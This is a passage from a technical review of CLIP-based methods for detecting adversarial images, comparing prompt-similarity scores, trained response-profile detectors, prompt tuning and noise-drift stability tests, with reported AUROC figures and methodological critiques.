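A high score is suspicious.

Suppose there are only two prompts, "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". Among clean images, similarity to the first prompt averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and similarity to the second averages 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.02. Their correlation is 0.5. When two standardised quantities are positively correlated, the first principal component always weights them equally, at 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 each.

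| Image | Similarity to "noise" | Similarity to "corrupted pixels" | Standardised | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.205 | 0.17 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0 |
| Crafted | 0.23 | 0.22 | 3 and 2 | 3.54 |

The scores of clean images have a standard deviation of √1.5 ≈ 1.22, so the crafted image's score is about 2.9 standard deviations above their average.

PCA determines a line but not which end of it is positive. Weights of −0.71 and −0.71 describe the clean images equally well, but they give the crafted image a score of −3.54. With the wrong sign, an AUROC of 92.5% becomes 7.5%. The paper gives no rule for choosing the sign. Because every prompt describes damage, one simple rule is to choose the sign that makes the sum of the weights positive, which requires no crafted images.

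This rule can fail if the weights differ in sign. If the correlation in the example were −0.5, the weights would be 0.71 and −0.71, which sum to zero. The crafted image would score 0.71, only 0.6 standard deviations from the average, because the increases on the two prompts would mostly cancel.

Krakover and colleagues chose prompts with low correlations so that each would contribute something different. But low correlations make the first principal component less stable. If all ten true correlations were zero, every direction would have the same variance, and chance differences among the 200 images would decide the weights. Attacks also need not stand out in the direction in which clean images vary most. The score works only if an attack changes it more than ordinary differences in subject do.

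Because cosine similarity uses vectors scaled to length 1, the whole calculation reduces to a single dot product with the scaled image embedding z:

score = z · w − b, where w = Σⱼ vⱼ tⱼ / dⱼ

Here tⱼ is the scaled embedding of prompt j, and b is a constant. The screen measures the image embedding's position along one direction, w, no matter how many prompts the defender writes. An attack that moves the image embedding at right angles to w does not change the score.

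The prompts can still be useful for finding a good direction, but they cannot each flag an image independently, because a rise on one prompt can offset a fall on another when they are combined in one sum. Taking the highest of the ten standardised or ranked similarities would avoid this. Krakover and colleagues tried a version based on the highest percentile. Its average AUROC was 91.53%, compared with 92.47% for PCA, so combining the prompts in one sum did no harm on the attacks they tested.

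### Results for attacks on separate classifiers

Krakover and colleagues tested A4D on classifier-targeted attacks using Tiny-ImageNet and StreetSurfaceVis, a collection of street photographs in five classes of road surface. They chose StreetSurfaceVis because it came out after CLIP, so good results are less likely to depend on pictures from CLIP's training data.

The table shows A4D's AUROC for each classifier under attack.

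| Attack | Wide-ResNet | ResNet34 | DeiT-Small | ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.64% | 94.70% | 99.24% | 93.80% |
| PGD | 99.67% | 98.01% | 98.16% | 95.38% |
| AutoAttack | 99.75% | 96.79% | 98.39% | 97.87% |
| BIM | 99.44% | 96.27% | 97.76% | 83.18% |
| Square | 93.61% | 95.57% | 97.84% | 98.24% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 78.03% | 86.27% | 77.31% | 62.83% |
| DeepFool | 77.55% | 85.64% | 78.62% | 63.47% |
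| Average | 92.53% | 93.32% | 92.47% | 84.97% |

A4D's performance varies widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. It detects most of the attacks with a budget of 8/255 very well, but scores only 63% to 86% on Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

For FGSM, a defender may not need CLIP. Krakover and colleagues also tested a wavelet method, which separates fine detail from coarse structure and estimates the noise in the fine detail. For FGSM, it matched A4D's 99.64% on Wide-ResNet and beat it on ResNet34, 99.58% to 94.70%. A4D did better on other attacks. On Wide-ResNet, the wavelet method scored 82.88% for BIM and 70.28% for Square, and it was at chance level for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool.

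They also ran the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues on the attacked classifier's features, once with separate settings for each attack and once with the same settings throughout. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, these two versions averaged 88.85% and 83.43% over six attacks. A4D averages 82.82% over the same six, about 6 percentage points below the first version and 0.6 below the second. Its overall average of 84.97% is higher than the second version's only because it also includes AutoAttack, on which A4D has one of its best results.

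However, the Mahalanobis score with fixed settings is much less reliable on other classifiers. On ResNet34 it averaged 38.92%, and only 13.14% for PGD, far below guessing. A4D showed no such drop on any of the four classifiers.

#### Why some attacks are harder to detect

Krakover and colleagues attribute the poor results for Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool to where these attacks change the image. They applied the Sobel filter, which finds edges, to the original images and the perturbations, and measured the correlation between the two sets of edges in 200 images for each attack on DeiT-Small. The correlation was higher for these two attacks than for the others. A perturbation that follows edges may look like a slight change in sharpness, which the prompts about noise and corruption describe less well.

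The size of the perturbation could also explain the difference. FGSM changes almost every colour value by the full 8/255, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool look for a small total change. The edge measurement does not separate the two explanations, but enlarging the Carlini-Wagner perturbations to FGSM's total size and scoring the images again could. If the AUROC stayed low, the edges would be the more likely cause.

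The results for BIM and PGD offer some further evidence that A4D responds to noise. The two attacks take similar steps, but PGD usually adds random noise to the image first. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, A4D's AUROC is 95.38% for PGD and 83.18% for BIM. The wavelet method shows a similar gap, with 87.33% for PGD and 69.88% for BIM.

### How the prompts were chosen

A prompt's wording can affect how well it works, even when the meaning stays almost the same. "An image with noise" is one of the ten prompts, but Krakover and colleagues found that "A noisy image" barely separated clean from crafted images for any attack. The difference presumably comes from how CLIP embeds the two phrases.

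Krakover and colleagues call A4D a zero-shot detector because it trains no model and computes its weights from clean images alone. But they selected the prompts by hand based on performance on a validation set, and they chose the PCA method by comparing results on attacked images, so information about the attacks influenced the design. A defender who wrote ten new prompts without testing them might get much worse results.

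For DeiT-Small, the published test figures are identical to those in the comparison used to choose PCA, so they are not an independent test of that choice. The resulting bias is probably small, because PCA beat the next best method by only about one percentage point. Choosing the prompts could have had a larger effect, given how badly "A noisy image" performed.

Attacks on Wide-ResNet, ResNet34 and ConvNeXt-Tiny provide a better test if the prompts were selected using only attacks on DeiT-Small, but the attack methods are still the same. A stricter test would select the prompts without Carlini-Wagner or Square, for example, and then measure detection on those attacks.

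### Response profiles from general prompts

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector uses 70 prompts that describe ordinary content in seven groups: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack may disturb how an image's similarities to these prompts relate to one another, even if the top class looks normal.

The detector uses 43 numbers, called features, that summarise the 70 similarities and some other measurements. These features make up the image's response profile.

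| Features | Number | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Category statistics | 28 | Total, average, spread and highest similarity within each of the seven groups |
| Concentration | 2 | How evenly the similarity is divided among the groups, and the lead of the top group |
| Prompt graph | 5 | How much similarities differ between related prompts |
| Diffusion | 3 | How the similarities change when related prompts are averaged |
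| Residuals | 2 | How unusual the similarities in the top two groups are compared with clean images |
| Stability | 2 | How much the embedding and the similarities change when the image changes slightly |
| Embedding length | 1 | The length of the image embedding |

To measure concentration, the detector computes each group's share m̃ₖ of the total positive similarity and then the entropy of the shares:

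H = −Σₖ m̃ₖ log m̃ₖ

Entropy is highest when all seven groups have the same share, which gives H = log 7 ≈ 1.946. For one clear picture of a ship, H was 1.923 and the top group's share was only 0.0116 higher than the next, so even this picture had almost the same total similarity to each group. Because the useful information is in these small differences, the researchers rescale every feature by its mean and variance over clean images before the network uses it.

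#### The prompt graph

The graph links each prompt to the prompts with the most similar text embeddings. Related prompts should usually have similar scores, and the graph energy measures how far an image departs from this:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ)², summed over linked pairs

Here Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between prompts i and j. Suppose "dog" is linked to "cat" and "car" to "truck", each with strength 1. A clean picture of a beagle has similarities of 0.26, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.16 to these four words, which gives an energy of 0.03² + 0.01² = 0.0010. If an attack changes the similarities to 0.20, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.16, the energy rises to 0.05² + 0.06² = 0.0061.

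The detector also computes the sum of squared differences at each prompt separately. The largest of these sums can reveal an attack that strongly disturbs only a few prompts and so might hardly affect the total.

Each diffusion step moves every similarity 15% of the way towards the average of its neighbours. In the example, one step changes the clean image's similarity to "dog" from 0.26 to 0.2555, and the crafted image's from 0.20 to 0.2075. The detector repeats the step several times and measures how far the 70 similarities have moved overall. Similarities that already vary smoothly over the graph change little.

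#### Residuals, stability and the final network

For each group of prompts, the detector learns the average similarities of clean images and how they vary together. The residual is the squared Mahalanobis distance of an image's similarities from that average. The detector keeps the residuals of the two groups with the largest shares, because an attack may affect both the main subject and its nearest competitor.

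The stability features compare the image with three copies that have been altered slightly, for example by a small shift, mild blur or different contrast. An attack often depends on exact colour values, so these changes can disturb a crafted image more than a clean one.

A network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units turns the 43 features into a score. Vashagh and Razavi-Far train it on clean and crafted images and leave CLIP unchanged. The training objective mainly rewards correct classification, with a small extra term that pushes the scores of crafted images above those of clean ones by a fixed margin.

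Some of the 43 features add no information. The average of the graph's squared differences per prompt is always 2/70 of the graph energy, because each linked pair counts once at each end. If all similarities are positive, as they often are in CLIP, the total for each group is its average multiplied by the number of prompts, so seven more features are redundant. The formula for embedding length uses an embedding already scaled to length 1, which would make that feature the same for every image. None of this harms the network much, but a simpler detector with about 34 features might work equally well.

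### Results on familiar and unfamiliar attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested their detector on encoder-targeted attacks. They used 70% of the images for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and trained a separate detector for each dataset, encoder and attack. When the training and test attacks were the same, AUROC ranged from 91.04% to 99.95% over 45 combinations.

They then trained detectors only on PGD images and tested them on the other four attacks. The table compares both kinds of training for the ViT-B/16 encoder. In each cell, the first figure is for a detector trained on the attack being tested, and the second is for one trained on PGD.

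| Attack in the test | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.59% / 90.35% | 98.23% / 93.40% | 99.52% / 98.71% |
| MI-FGSM | 98.58% / 95.07% | 96.98% / 94.06% | 99.77% / 99.50% |
| Flow | 99.91% / 96.60% | 99.48% / 92.30% | 99.68% / 96.56% |
| AutoAttack | 99.01% / 97.84% | 99.44% / 98.52% | 99.87% / 99.81% |

Across all three encoders, the detectors trained on PGD had an AUROC between 90.13% and 99.81%. They learned something more general than the PGD pattern, because Carlini-Wagner limits the change differently and Flow warps the image instead of adding to pixel values. Performance can still drop considerably. For Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, the chance that the detector rates a clean image as more suspicious than an adversarial one rises from 0.4% to 9.7%.

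MI-FGSM and AutoAttack are easier tests of generalisation because they resemble PGD. MI-FGSM also takes repeated gradient steps, and AutoAttack's standard set includes improved versions of PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, Vashagh and Razavi-Far replaced the standard AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative method that is even closer to PGD. This could explain why, for ViT-B/32 on that dataset, a detector trained on PGD reached 92.20% for AutoAttack, while one trained on AutoAttack reached 91.04%.

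The response-profile detector's results on Carlini-Wagner attacks are not comparable with A4D's, though they seem far better. In the response-profile tests, the attack targets the same encoder that the detector uses, and its settings require the wrong class to lead by a clear margin. The detector was also trained on many crafted images. Testing both detectors on the same attacked classifiers would show how much of the difference comes from the detectors themselves.

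Each detector was also tested on the dataset it was trained on. An operator would need further tests to know whether a detector trained on CIFAR-10 works on ordinary photographs.

### What each group of features adds

Vashagh and Razavi-Far measured how much the features contribute by training detectors without some of the feature groups. They used PGD images from CIFAR-10 with the ViT-B/16 encoder. The last column is the share of crafted images caught at a threshold that flags 5% of clean images. "Category" includes the two concentration features, and "graph" includes the three diffusion features.

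| Features used | Number | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC | Caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category | 30 | 87.08% | 87.30% | 94.69% | 74.10% |
| Category and residuals | 32 | 88.12% | 88.05% | 95.29% | 76.45% |
| Category and graph | 38 | 90.75% | 90.82% | 96.71% | 83.95% |
| Category and stability | 32 | 92.10% | 92.05% | 97.78% | 88.25% |
| Category, graph and residuals | 40 | 90.90% | 90.76% | 97.18% | 86.55% |
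| Category, graph and stability | 40 | 93.60% | 93.53% | 98.55% | 92.20% |
| All features | 43 | 94.08% | 93.94% | 98.70% | 92.85% |

F1 combines the share of crafted images the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The two stability features help most, reducing the share of missed images from 25.9% to 11.8%. The eight graph features reduce it to 16.1%. Using both sets reduces it to 7.8%, so they seem to detect partly different images. The residuals add little when added to the others. The complete detector's AUROC was 98.70% here but 98.87% in the main results for the same encoder, dataset and attack, so differences of 0.2 percentage points may not mean anything.

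Every version in the table includes the category statistics, so the table does not show how well the stability features work alone. The researchers could measure stability without any prompts, because one of the two stability features compares only image embeddings. If that feature alone gave an AUROC near 98%, the 70 prompts would contribute little.

It is also unclear whether the meaning of the prompts matters. Each similarity is the image embedding's position along one direction, and 70 random directions would also give 70 numbers. The network could also take the embedding itself as input. Training the network on the same images with each of these three inputs would show whether the prompts' subjects help to detect attacks.

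The ablation covers only PGD, an attack the detectors were also trained on. Features that help with PGD could be less useful for Flow, which warps images without adding noise. Repeating the ablation with detectors trained on PGD and tested on Flow would show which features account for the good results on unfamiliar attacks.

### Learning the prompts and adjusting the embedding

A researcher can also let training find the prompts. In prompt tuning, the text encoder receives a series of adjustable vectors in place of ordinary words, followed by a fixed label:

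[V₁] [V₂] … [Vₙ] "Clean"

[V₁] [V₂] … [Vₙ] "Adversarial"

Each V is a vector with the same number of dimensions as a word embedding, but it need not correspond to a real word. Training keeps both encoders fixed and adjusts only these vectors, so that clean images become more similar to the first prompt and crafted images to the second.

Zhang and colleagues combined prompt tuning with an adapter, a small network that modifies the image embedding f after CLIP has computed it:

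A(f) = ReLU(fᵀ W₁) W₂

f* = α A(f) + (1 − α) f

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and α controls how much of the original embedding the adapter replaces. The mixture keeps part of what CLIP originally learned, and the adapter can strengthen traces of an attack that CLIP normally gives little weight. The full detector, called the fusion model, links the two parts through an attention layer and averages their confidence scores.

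The fusion model was trained on face images from the CelebA collections, using 1,000 crafted images from each of eight attacks. When the training set included all eight attacks, the model was 99.80% to 99.87% accurate.

| Detector | Trained parameters | Accuracy on FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained as a detector | 11.18 million | 97.92% |
| Prompt tuning only | 0.012 million | 99.49% |
| Adapter only | 0.59 million | 99.82% |
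| Fusion model | 0.59 million | 99.87% |

Prompt tuning does nearly as well as the other methods while training only about 12,000 parameters (16 vectors of 768 numbers each). A very small change to the text side is therefore enough to separate these images.

The near-perfect results might partly reflect how the researchers prepared the images. They say the clean images came from CelebA and the attacked ones were made from CelebA-HQ, a higher-quality version. If that is accurate, a detector could learn to recognise the difference in quality. The fusion model also had the same accuracy, 99.87%, on seven of the eight attacks, as one would expect if it recognised almost every image from the attacked group regardless of the attack. Attacking the same files that serve as clean examples would rule out this explanation.

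#### Attacks missing from the training set

Zhang and colleagues also trained the fusion model on one attack at a time and tested it on all eight. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD, MI-FGSM, three other variants of FGSM, and TIPIM, which is a method for protecting people's identity in photographs. Detection transferred well between most pairs of attacks. For example, a model trained on FGSM had an accuracy of 99.80% on PGD and 99.85% on BIM.

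The weakest transfer was from FGSM to TIPIM, with an accuracy of 94.47% and a macro-F1 of 84.39%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for clean and crafted images, so it weights the two classes equally regardless of size. The gap between the two figures implies that one class was much larger than the other in the test.

These figures leave the detection rate uncertain. Suppose a test has 1,000 images, and the detector misses 55 crafted ones without raising any false alarms. It misses 44% of the crafted images if there are 125 of them, but only 6% if there are 930. Accuracy is 94.5% and macro-F1 about 84.4% in both cases. An operator would need separate error rates for clean and crafted images.

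Attack strength also matters. The researchers repeated the experiment at a different perturbation budget, comparing 5/255 with 10/255, and the macro-F1 for the same transfer was 98.76%. This higher figure is probably for the larger budget, because a stronger perturbation leaves more to detect.

All eight attacks use gradients, and most are close variants of FGSM, so the experiment does not show whether the detector would detect DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner or a warp. It also tests only faces, which differ much less from each other than ordinary photographs do.

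#### Fixed and learned prompts compared

Stein, Mahyari and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Adversarial Defense*, measured how much prompt tuning improves on a fixed prompt. The task was to detect images with backdoor triggers, patterns that make a model give a chosen answer because someone planted that response during its training. They placed three trainable vectors before the words "clean" and "backdoored", starting from the embeddings of "a photo of". In each test, they left one trigger type out of the prompt tuning and measured accuracy on it.

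On CIFAR-10, the learned vectors averaged 86.20% accuracy. The original words "a photo of" gave between 49.90% and 54.01%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On German traffic signs, the original words did somewhat better, with 51.59% to 74.11%, but the learned vectors still averaged 86.24%.

Fixed prompts might still be useful despite this result. Stein and colleagues assign each image to whichever label it resembles more, so if CLIP gives nearly every image a higher similarity to "clean", almost all of them are classified as clean. The difference between the two similarities might still be informative with a better threshold. A4D avoids this problem by comparing each similarity with its usual value for clean images. Measuring AUROC for the fixed prompt would show how much of the gain comes from better vectors and how much from a better threshold.

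#### Training CLIP to ignore the perturbation

Training can also make an encoder less sensitive to attacks, which helps with a different kind of screening. A black-box attacker often sends a model many slightly different versions of one image and uses the answers to find a harmful perturbation. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects these repeated queries by storing the embeddings of earlier images from all users and looking for a close match.

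This requires different versions of a picture to have similar embeddings, even after an attack. Wang and colleagues therefore add trainable vectors to the input of CLIP's image encoder. They make two altered copies of each ImageNet picture and train the vectors to bring the copies' embeddings together. They do the same with PGD-attacked versions of the copies, and give both parts of the training equal weight.

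Wang and colleagues' screen detected more than 99% of attacks within five queries, across seven attack methods. It works by matching related images across queries, so it can't detect an adversarial image that an attacker prepares on another model and submits only once. Two innocent copies of a popular photograph could also trigger it, so they suggest returning the stored answer to the earlier query instead of rejecting the image.

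#### Class names as a guide for training

*CLIP-guided Adversarial Example Detection via Latent Mutual Information* (Ma, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses CLIP's text embeddings to guide a separately trained detector. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. According to Vashagh and Razavi-Far, the text embeddings serve as semantic priors (prior information about what the images should contain) and help shape the representation the detector learns.

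In this design, text is useful during training even if the final detector does not score images by their similarity to prompts. Vashagh and Razavi-Far describe the method but do not test it, so their results do not show how it compares on unseen attacks.

### Was A4D the first?

Krakover and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, A4D is the first attempt to use CLIP "for such a task". They repeat the claim in the summary on the paper's web page. The paper appears at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference.

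If the task is detecting adversarial images in general, the claim is wrong. In June 2024, *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues) proposed generating a new picture from a model's description of an image and comparing the two with image encoders, including CLIP's. *AdvQDet* used a tuned CLIP encoder to detect attacks in August 2024. Zhang and colleagues published their detector in April 2025, and the predecessor of GeoDetect appeared the same year. *TTP* (2025) also addresses adversarial detection on vision-language models. A4D's reference list includes several papers that use CLIP to find anomalies in images, but none of the earlier works above.

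The sentence before the claim describes a narrower task, a "completely black-box, zero-shot" detector based on similarities to prompts. The earlier methods of Fares, Wang and Zhang do not fit that description because *MirrorCheck* needs the protected model's output, *AdvQDet* needs a record of past queries and a tuned encoder, and Zhang's detector is trained on crafted images. A4D may therefore be the first to screen single images for attacks on an unknown classifier using only fixed prompts about damage, although the researchers used attacked images to choose its design.

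## Stability under noise and small transformations

A screen can also alter the incoming image slightly and measure how far its embedding moves. Whether the embeddings of crafted or clean images move more depends on the strength of the alteration. In tests on CLIP, crafted images were more stable than clean ones under weak noise and less stable under strong noise.

### Measuring the movement

The screen makes n altered copies of the image and embeds the original and the copies. Let z be the embedding of the original and zᵢ the embedding of copy i, all scaled to length 1. Vashagh and Razavi-Far compute the average cosine stability

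S = (1/n) Σᵢ z · zᵢ

and the similarity drift

Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖s − sᵢ‖

where s and sᵢ are the lists of similarities to their 70 general prompts. An image whose embedding does not move at all has S = 1 and Δ = 0.

The CIFAR-10 picture of a ship mentioned earlier had an S of 0.6781, which corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.80 between the picture and its copies. Its Δ was 0.1241, which corresponds to a change of about 0.015 in each similarity. Even an alteration that looks harmless can therefore move an embedding a long way. A defender has to compare the scores with those of other clean images.

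The similarity drift can miss movements that S detects. Seventy prompt embeddings span at most 70 of the 512 dimensions of a typical CLIP embedding, and a movement at right angles to all the prompt embeddings leaves every similarity unchanged.

### False stability and its reversal

*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP's classification produce "falsely stable" images. Its defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds weak random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves relative to its length. If this ratio is unusually small, TTC treats the image as adversarial and tries to correct it by pushing the embedding as far as possible from its current position.

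Malik and colleagues repeated the measurement over a wide range of noise strengths. They define the drift of an image x as

τ(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

where f is the image encoder and x′ is the noisy copy. Uniform noise of strength 24/255 changes each colour value by a random amount of up to 24 steps in either direction.

Their main tests used a CLIP model with a ViT-L/14 encoder and eight datasets covering general objects, pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, textures, satellite images and human actions. They crafted the adversarial images with 100 steps of PGD against the same model. On average, adversarial images drifted slightly less than clean ones under weak noise, but much more as the noise grew.

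The reversal also appeared on ImageNet and four of its variants, with OpenAI's original ViT-L/14 model, at attack budgets of 1/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and when attacks targeted the visual features instead of the class scores. Gaussian noise gave the same pattern, and crafted images also drifted more under strong changes of colour or geometry.

#### How well strong noise separates the images

Malik and colleagues chose a noise strength of 24/255 and flagged images with a drift above 0.85. This rule flagged 9.7% of clean images on average, while the weak-noise rule flagged more than 25% at its best setting of 2/255.

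The reported results are average drifts and classification accuracy rather than an AUROC, but the detection rate can be estimated from the accuracy figures. CLIP classifies 70.9% of the crafted images correctly when TTC's correction is applied to every image, and 69.6% when it is applied only to images flagged under strong noise. Since CLIP gets almost no crafted image right without the correction, the strong-noise screen missed about 2% of the images that the correction could have repaired. The weak-noise rule missed about the same share, with an accuracy of 69.7%, but raised more than twice as many false alarms.

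This estimate does not cover crafted images that the correction cannot repair. The researchers also chose the noise strength and threshold on the same eight datasets, which probably makes the results slightly optimistic.

The false alarm rate varies widely between datasets, which the average does not show. In a test that combined the screen with another defence, accuracy on clean satellite images fell from 54.96% to 43.74%, while no other dataset lost more than about 1.1 percentage points. Only flagged images received the extra correction, so the screen must have flagged at least about 11% of the clean satellite images.

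### A threshold that points the wrong way

A rule that flags images with low drift under weak noise fails if the operator increases the noise but still flags low drift. The table gives invented drift values for four clean and four adversarial images.

| Image | Drift under weak noise | Drift under strong noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Clean 2 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
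| Clean 3 | 0.27 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Clean 4 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Crafted 1 | 0.13 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Crafted 2 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Crafted 3 | 0.19 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Crafted 4 | 0.24 | 1.10 | 0.86 |

Under weak noise, flagging every drift below 0.2 catches three of the crafted images and raises one false alarm, and the AUROC is 81%. Under strong noise, the same rule flags nothing because every drift is larger. Raising the threshold to 0.65 flags two clean images and no crafted ones. If low drift still counts as suspicious, the AUROC under strong noise is 6%.

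Reversing the rule to flag drifts above 0.85 catches three crafted images without a false alarm, and the AUROC is 94%. At some strength between the two, the average drifts are equal, and flagging in either direction may work little better than guessing.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, use both noise levels. They measure the drift at 32/255, subtract the drift at 4/255 and divide by the length of the original embedding:

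score = (‖f(x + δ₃₂) − f(x)‖ − ‖f(x + δ₄) − f(x)‖) / ‖f(x)‖

An image counts as crafted if its score is above 0.32. The subtraction helps when some clean images are sensitive to any noise. In the table, the first crafted image drifts less under strong noise than the fourth clean one, but its difference is larger, so a threshold on the difference correctly separates the crafted images from the clean ones for all eight images.

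Dividing the movement by the embedding's length may also help. Deng and colleagues found that strong attacks tend to shorten the embedding. If an attack shortens it from 10 to 8, the same movement of 5 counts as 0.625 instead of 0.5. Average cosine stability does not reflect this shortening because it scales every embedding to length 1.

When Deng and colleagues replaced their score with TTC's weak-noise rule, average accuracy on adversarial images across 16 datasets fell from 55.11% to 46.72% for PGD and from 56.86% to 10.38% for AutoAttack, at an attack budget of 1/255. These accuracies reflect the whole defence, in which the score also sets the correction strength, so they are not detection rates. The large drop for AutoAttack still suggests that low drift under weak noise is a poor indicator of some attacks.

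### Why the order reverses

Malik and colleagues explain the reversal by proposing that crafted images lie in fragile regions off the clean manifold. Weak noise leaves the embedding inside such a region, so it hardly moves, but strong noise disrupts the perturbation, and the embedding moves back towards where a noisy clean image would lie.

Noise that cancels an attack can increase the crafted image's drift, which is the distance its embedding moves when noise is added. Suppose an attack moves an embedding by 0.8, and strong noise moves a clean embedding by 0.6 at right angles to the attack. If the noise also cancels the attack, the crafted image ends up where the noisy clean image would be. Its drift is then √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the clean image.

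The measurements fit this account. When Malik and colleagues plotted the movements in two dimensions, those caused by strong noise pointed away from those caused by the attack, which would make the return path even longer than in the model. Crafted images with strong noise also overlapped with clean images given the same noise. Adding uniform noise of 48/255 to every image raised CLIP's accuracy on crafted images from 0.01% to 60.5%.

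The strength of the noise seems to matter more than its distribution. In a parallel test, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 31 steps gave 60.4% accuracy, almost the same as uniform noise of 48/255, which has a standard deviation of about 28 steps.

Under the model, an attack that moves the embedding only a little is also hard to detect. If the attack moved the embedding by 0.2 instead of 0.8, the crafted image's drift would be 0.63, barely above the clean value of 0.6. The drift tests here all used attacks on CLIP itself, so they don't show how well the method works when the attacker targets a separate classifier.

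#### Adversarially trained encoders

The drift signal almost disappears when the encoder has been adversarially trained. Malik and colleagues tested FARE, a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on adversarial ImageNet images, and DeltaCLIP-L, which was adversarially trained on a much larger dataset. For both encoders, clean and adversarial images drifted by nearly the same amount at every noise strength, with no clear crossing point.

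This agrees with the simple model. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to embed an adversarial image close to the original, so the attack moves the embedding only slightly and noise has little to undo.

But these encoders still misclassify many crafted images. On the eight datasets, FARE classified 25.86% correctly and DeltaCLIP-L 49.86%. A defender who replaces ordinary CLIP with one of them gets a more robust classifier but loses this method of detecting the attacks that still succeed.

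Deng and colleagues' defence raised the accuracy of ordinary CLIP on crafted images from 2.70% to 55.11%, but raised that of a fine-tuned FARE model only from 29.07% to 35.41%. They attribute the smaller gain to the defence's dependence on how CLIP's features respond to noise.

### Stability in a trained detector

Stability features were the most useful addition to Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response profiles, even though the transformations were deliberately weak. This result is compatible with false stability because their network learned from both clean and crafted images, so it could flag unusually high stability, unusually low stability or both. The improvement in AUROC shows that the features help separate crafted images from clean ones, but not whether crafted images are more or less stable.

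A transformation that looks weak may have a strong effect on the embedding. The ship picture's embedding moved by about 0.80, close to the drift threshold of 0.85 that Malik and colleagues used under strong noise. The encoders and pictures differ, and the comparison assumes embeddings of length 1 in both cases, but a small shift or mild blur could still need to be grouped with strong noise rather than weak noise. Comparing the average S of clean and crafted images under each transformation would show which group it belongs in.

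A defender without examples of crafted images could flag unusual drift in either direction. To flag 5% of clean images, the defender would set thresholds at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of clean drift. Each threshold is stricter than a single threshold that flags 5%, so the screen catches fewer crafted images than a one-sided rule with the right direction, but it does not fail completely if the direction changes.

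A trained network can still misjudge images from a new attack. If PGD makes images less stable under the chosen transformations and the new attack makes them more stable, a network trained only on PGD may rate the new attack's images as especially normal.

### Checking whether the label survives

A simpler rule is to classify the original image and a noisy copy, and flag the image if the two predicted labels differ. With several noisy copies, the screen can flag the image if too many of their labels differ from the original's.

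Malik and colleagues' accuracy figures show roughly how this rule would perform with one copy. Noise of 4/255 restored almost no correct labels, so most crafted images probably kept their wrong label and would pass. At 48/255, 60.5% of crafted images regained the right label, so the rule would catch at least that share, and more if other images moved from one wrong label to another.

Some clean images also change label. Accuracy on clean images fell from 76.1% to about 65.5% at 48/255, so the rule would flag at least 10.6% of them. The rate is probably higher, because some images that CLIP already misclassified would also change label.

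Comparing labels gives less information than measuring the drift. A clean photograph of a beagle near the boundary with "basset hound" can change label after a tiny movement, while a crafted image deep inside the wrong class can move a long way and keep its label. The result also depends on the class list, since a label is more likely to change when the list has 100 similar dog breeds than when it has one breed, one car and one flower. However, the label rule is practical when the embedding is inaccessible, because it needs only the classifier's answers.

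### The direction of the movement

Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, test whether different transformations move the embedding in the same direction. They make five copies of the image, one flipped horizontally and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. For each copy they compute

dᵢ = f(x) − f(xᵢ)

and then the average cosine similarity between these movements and their mean d̄:

consistency = (1/5) Σᵢ cos(dᵢ, d̄)

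If every transformation of an adversarial image undoes part of the attack, the transformations move the image's embedding in a similar direction. For a clean image, the directions should differ. The defence therefore measures how consistent the directions are, treats an image as adversarial if the consistency is above 0.85, and corrects its embedding. In tests with PGD images, Su and Balogh report an AUROC of nearly 100%.

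A small calculation shows what the threshold requires. Suppose undoing the attack moves the embedding by a, and each transformation adds a movement of length e in an unrelated direction. Then

consistency = √[(a² + e²/5) / (a² + e²)]

This value is 0.45 without an attack, 0.77 if the attack's movement is as long as the transformation's, and 0.92 if it is twice as long. To exceed 0.85, the attack's movement has to be about 1.4 times as long as the transformation's.

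Real clean images appear to have a consistency above 0.45, possibly because the rotations have effects in common, such as tilting the horizon. When Su and Balogh lowered the threshold to 0.7 or less, accuracy on clean images became extremely low, which implies that the defence was altering many of them. The useful range for the threshold is therefore narrow.

The defence is less accurate against attacks that stop early, as the calculation suggests. On six datasets, its accuracy on adversarial images fell from 81.4% for ordinary PGD to 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as the label changed. For attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class, accuracy was 35.4%. Because CLIP alone classified almost none of these images correctly, these accuracies are approximate lower limits on the share of images detected. Detection rates could be much higher, since the defence may detect an image and then correct it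 in the wrong direction.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of transformation. When random colour changes replaced flips and rotations, accuracy on crafted images fell from 76.6% to 2.7% on five datasets. Malik and colleagues found, however, that how far the embedding drifts under strong colour changes does separate clean from crafted images, so such changes may reveal an attack without moving the embedding in a consistent direction. A defender who changes the transformations must therefore recheck the score and its threshold.

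## Checking the downstream model's answer against the embedding

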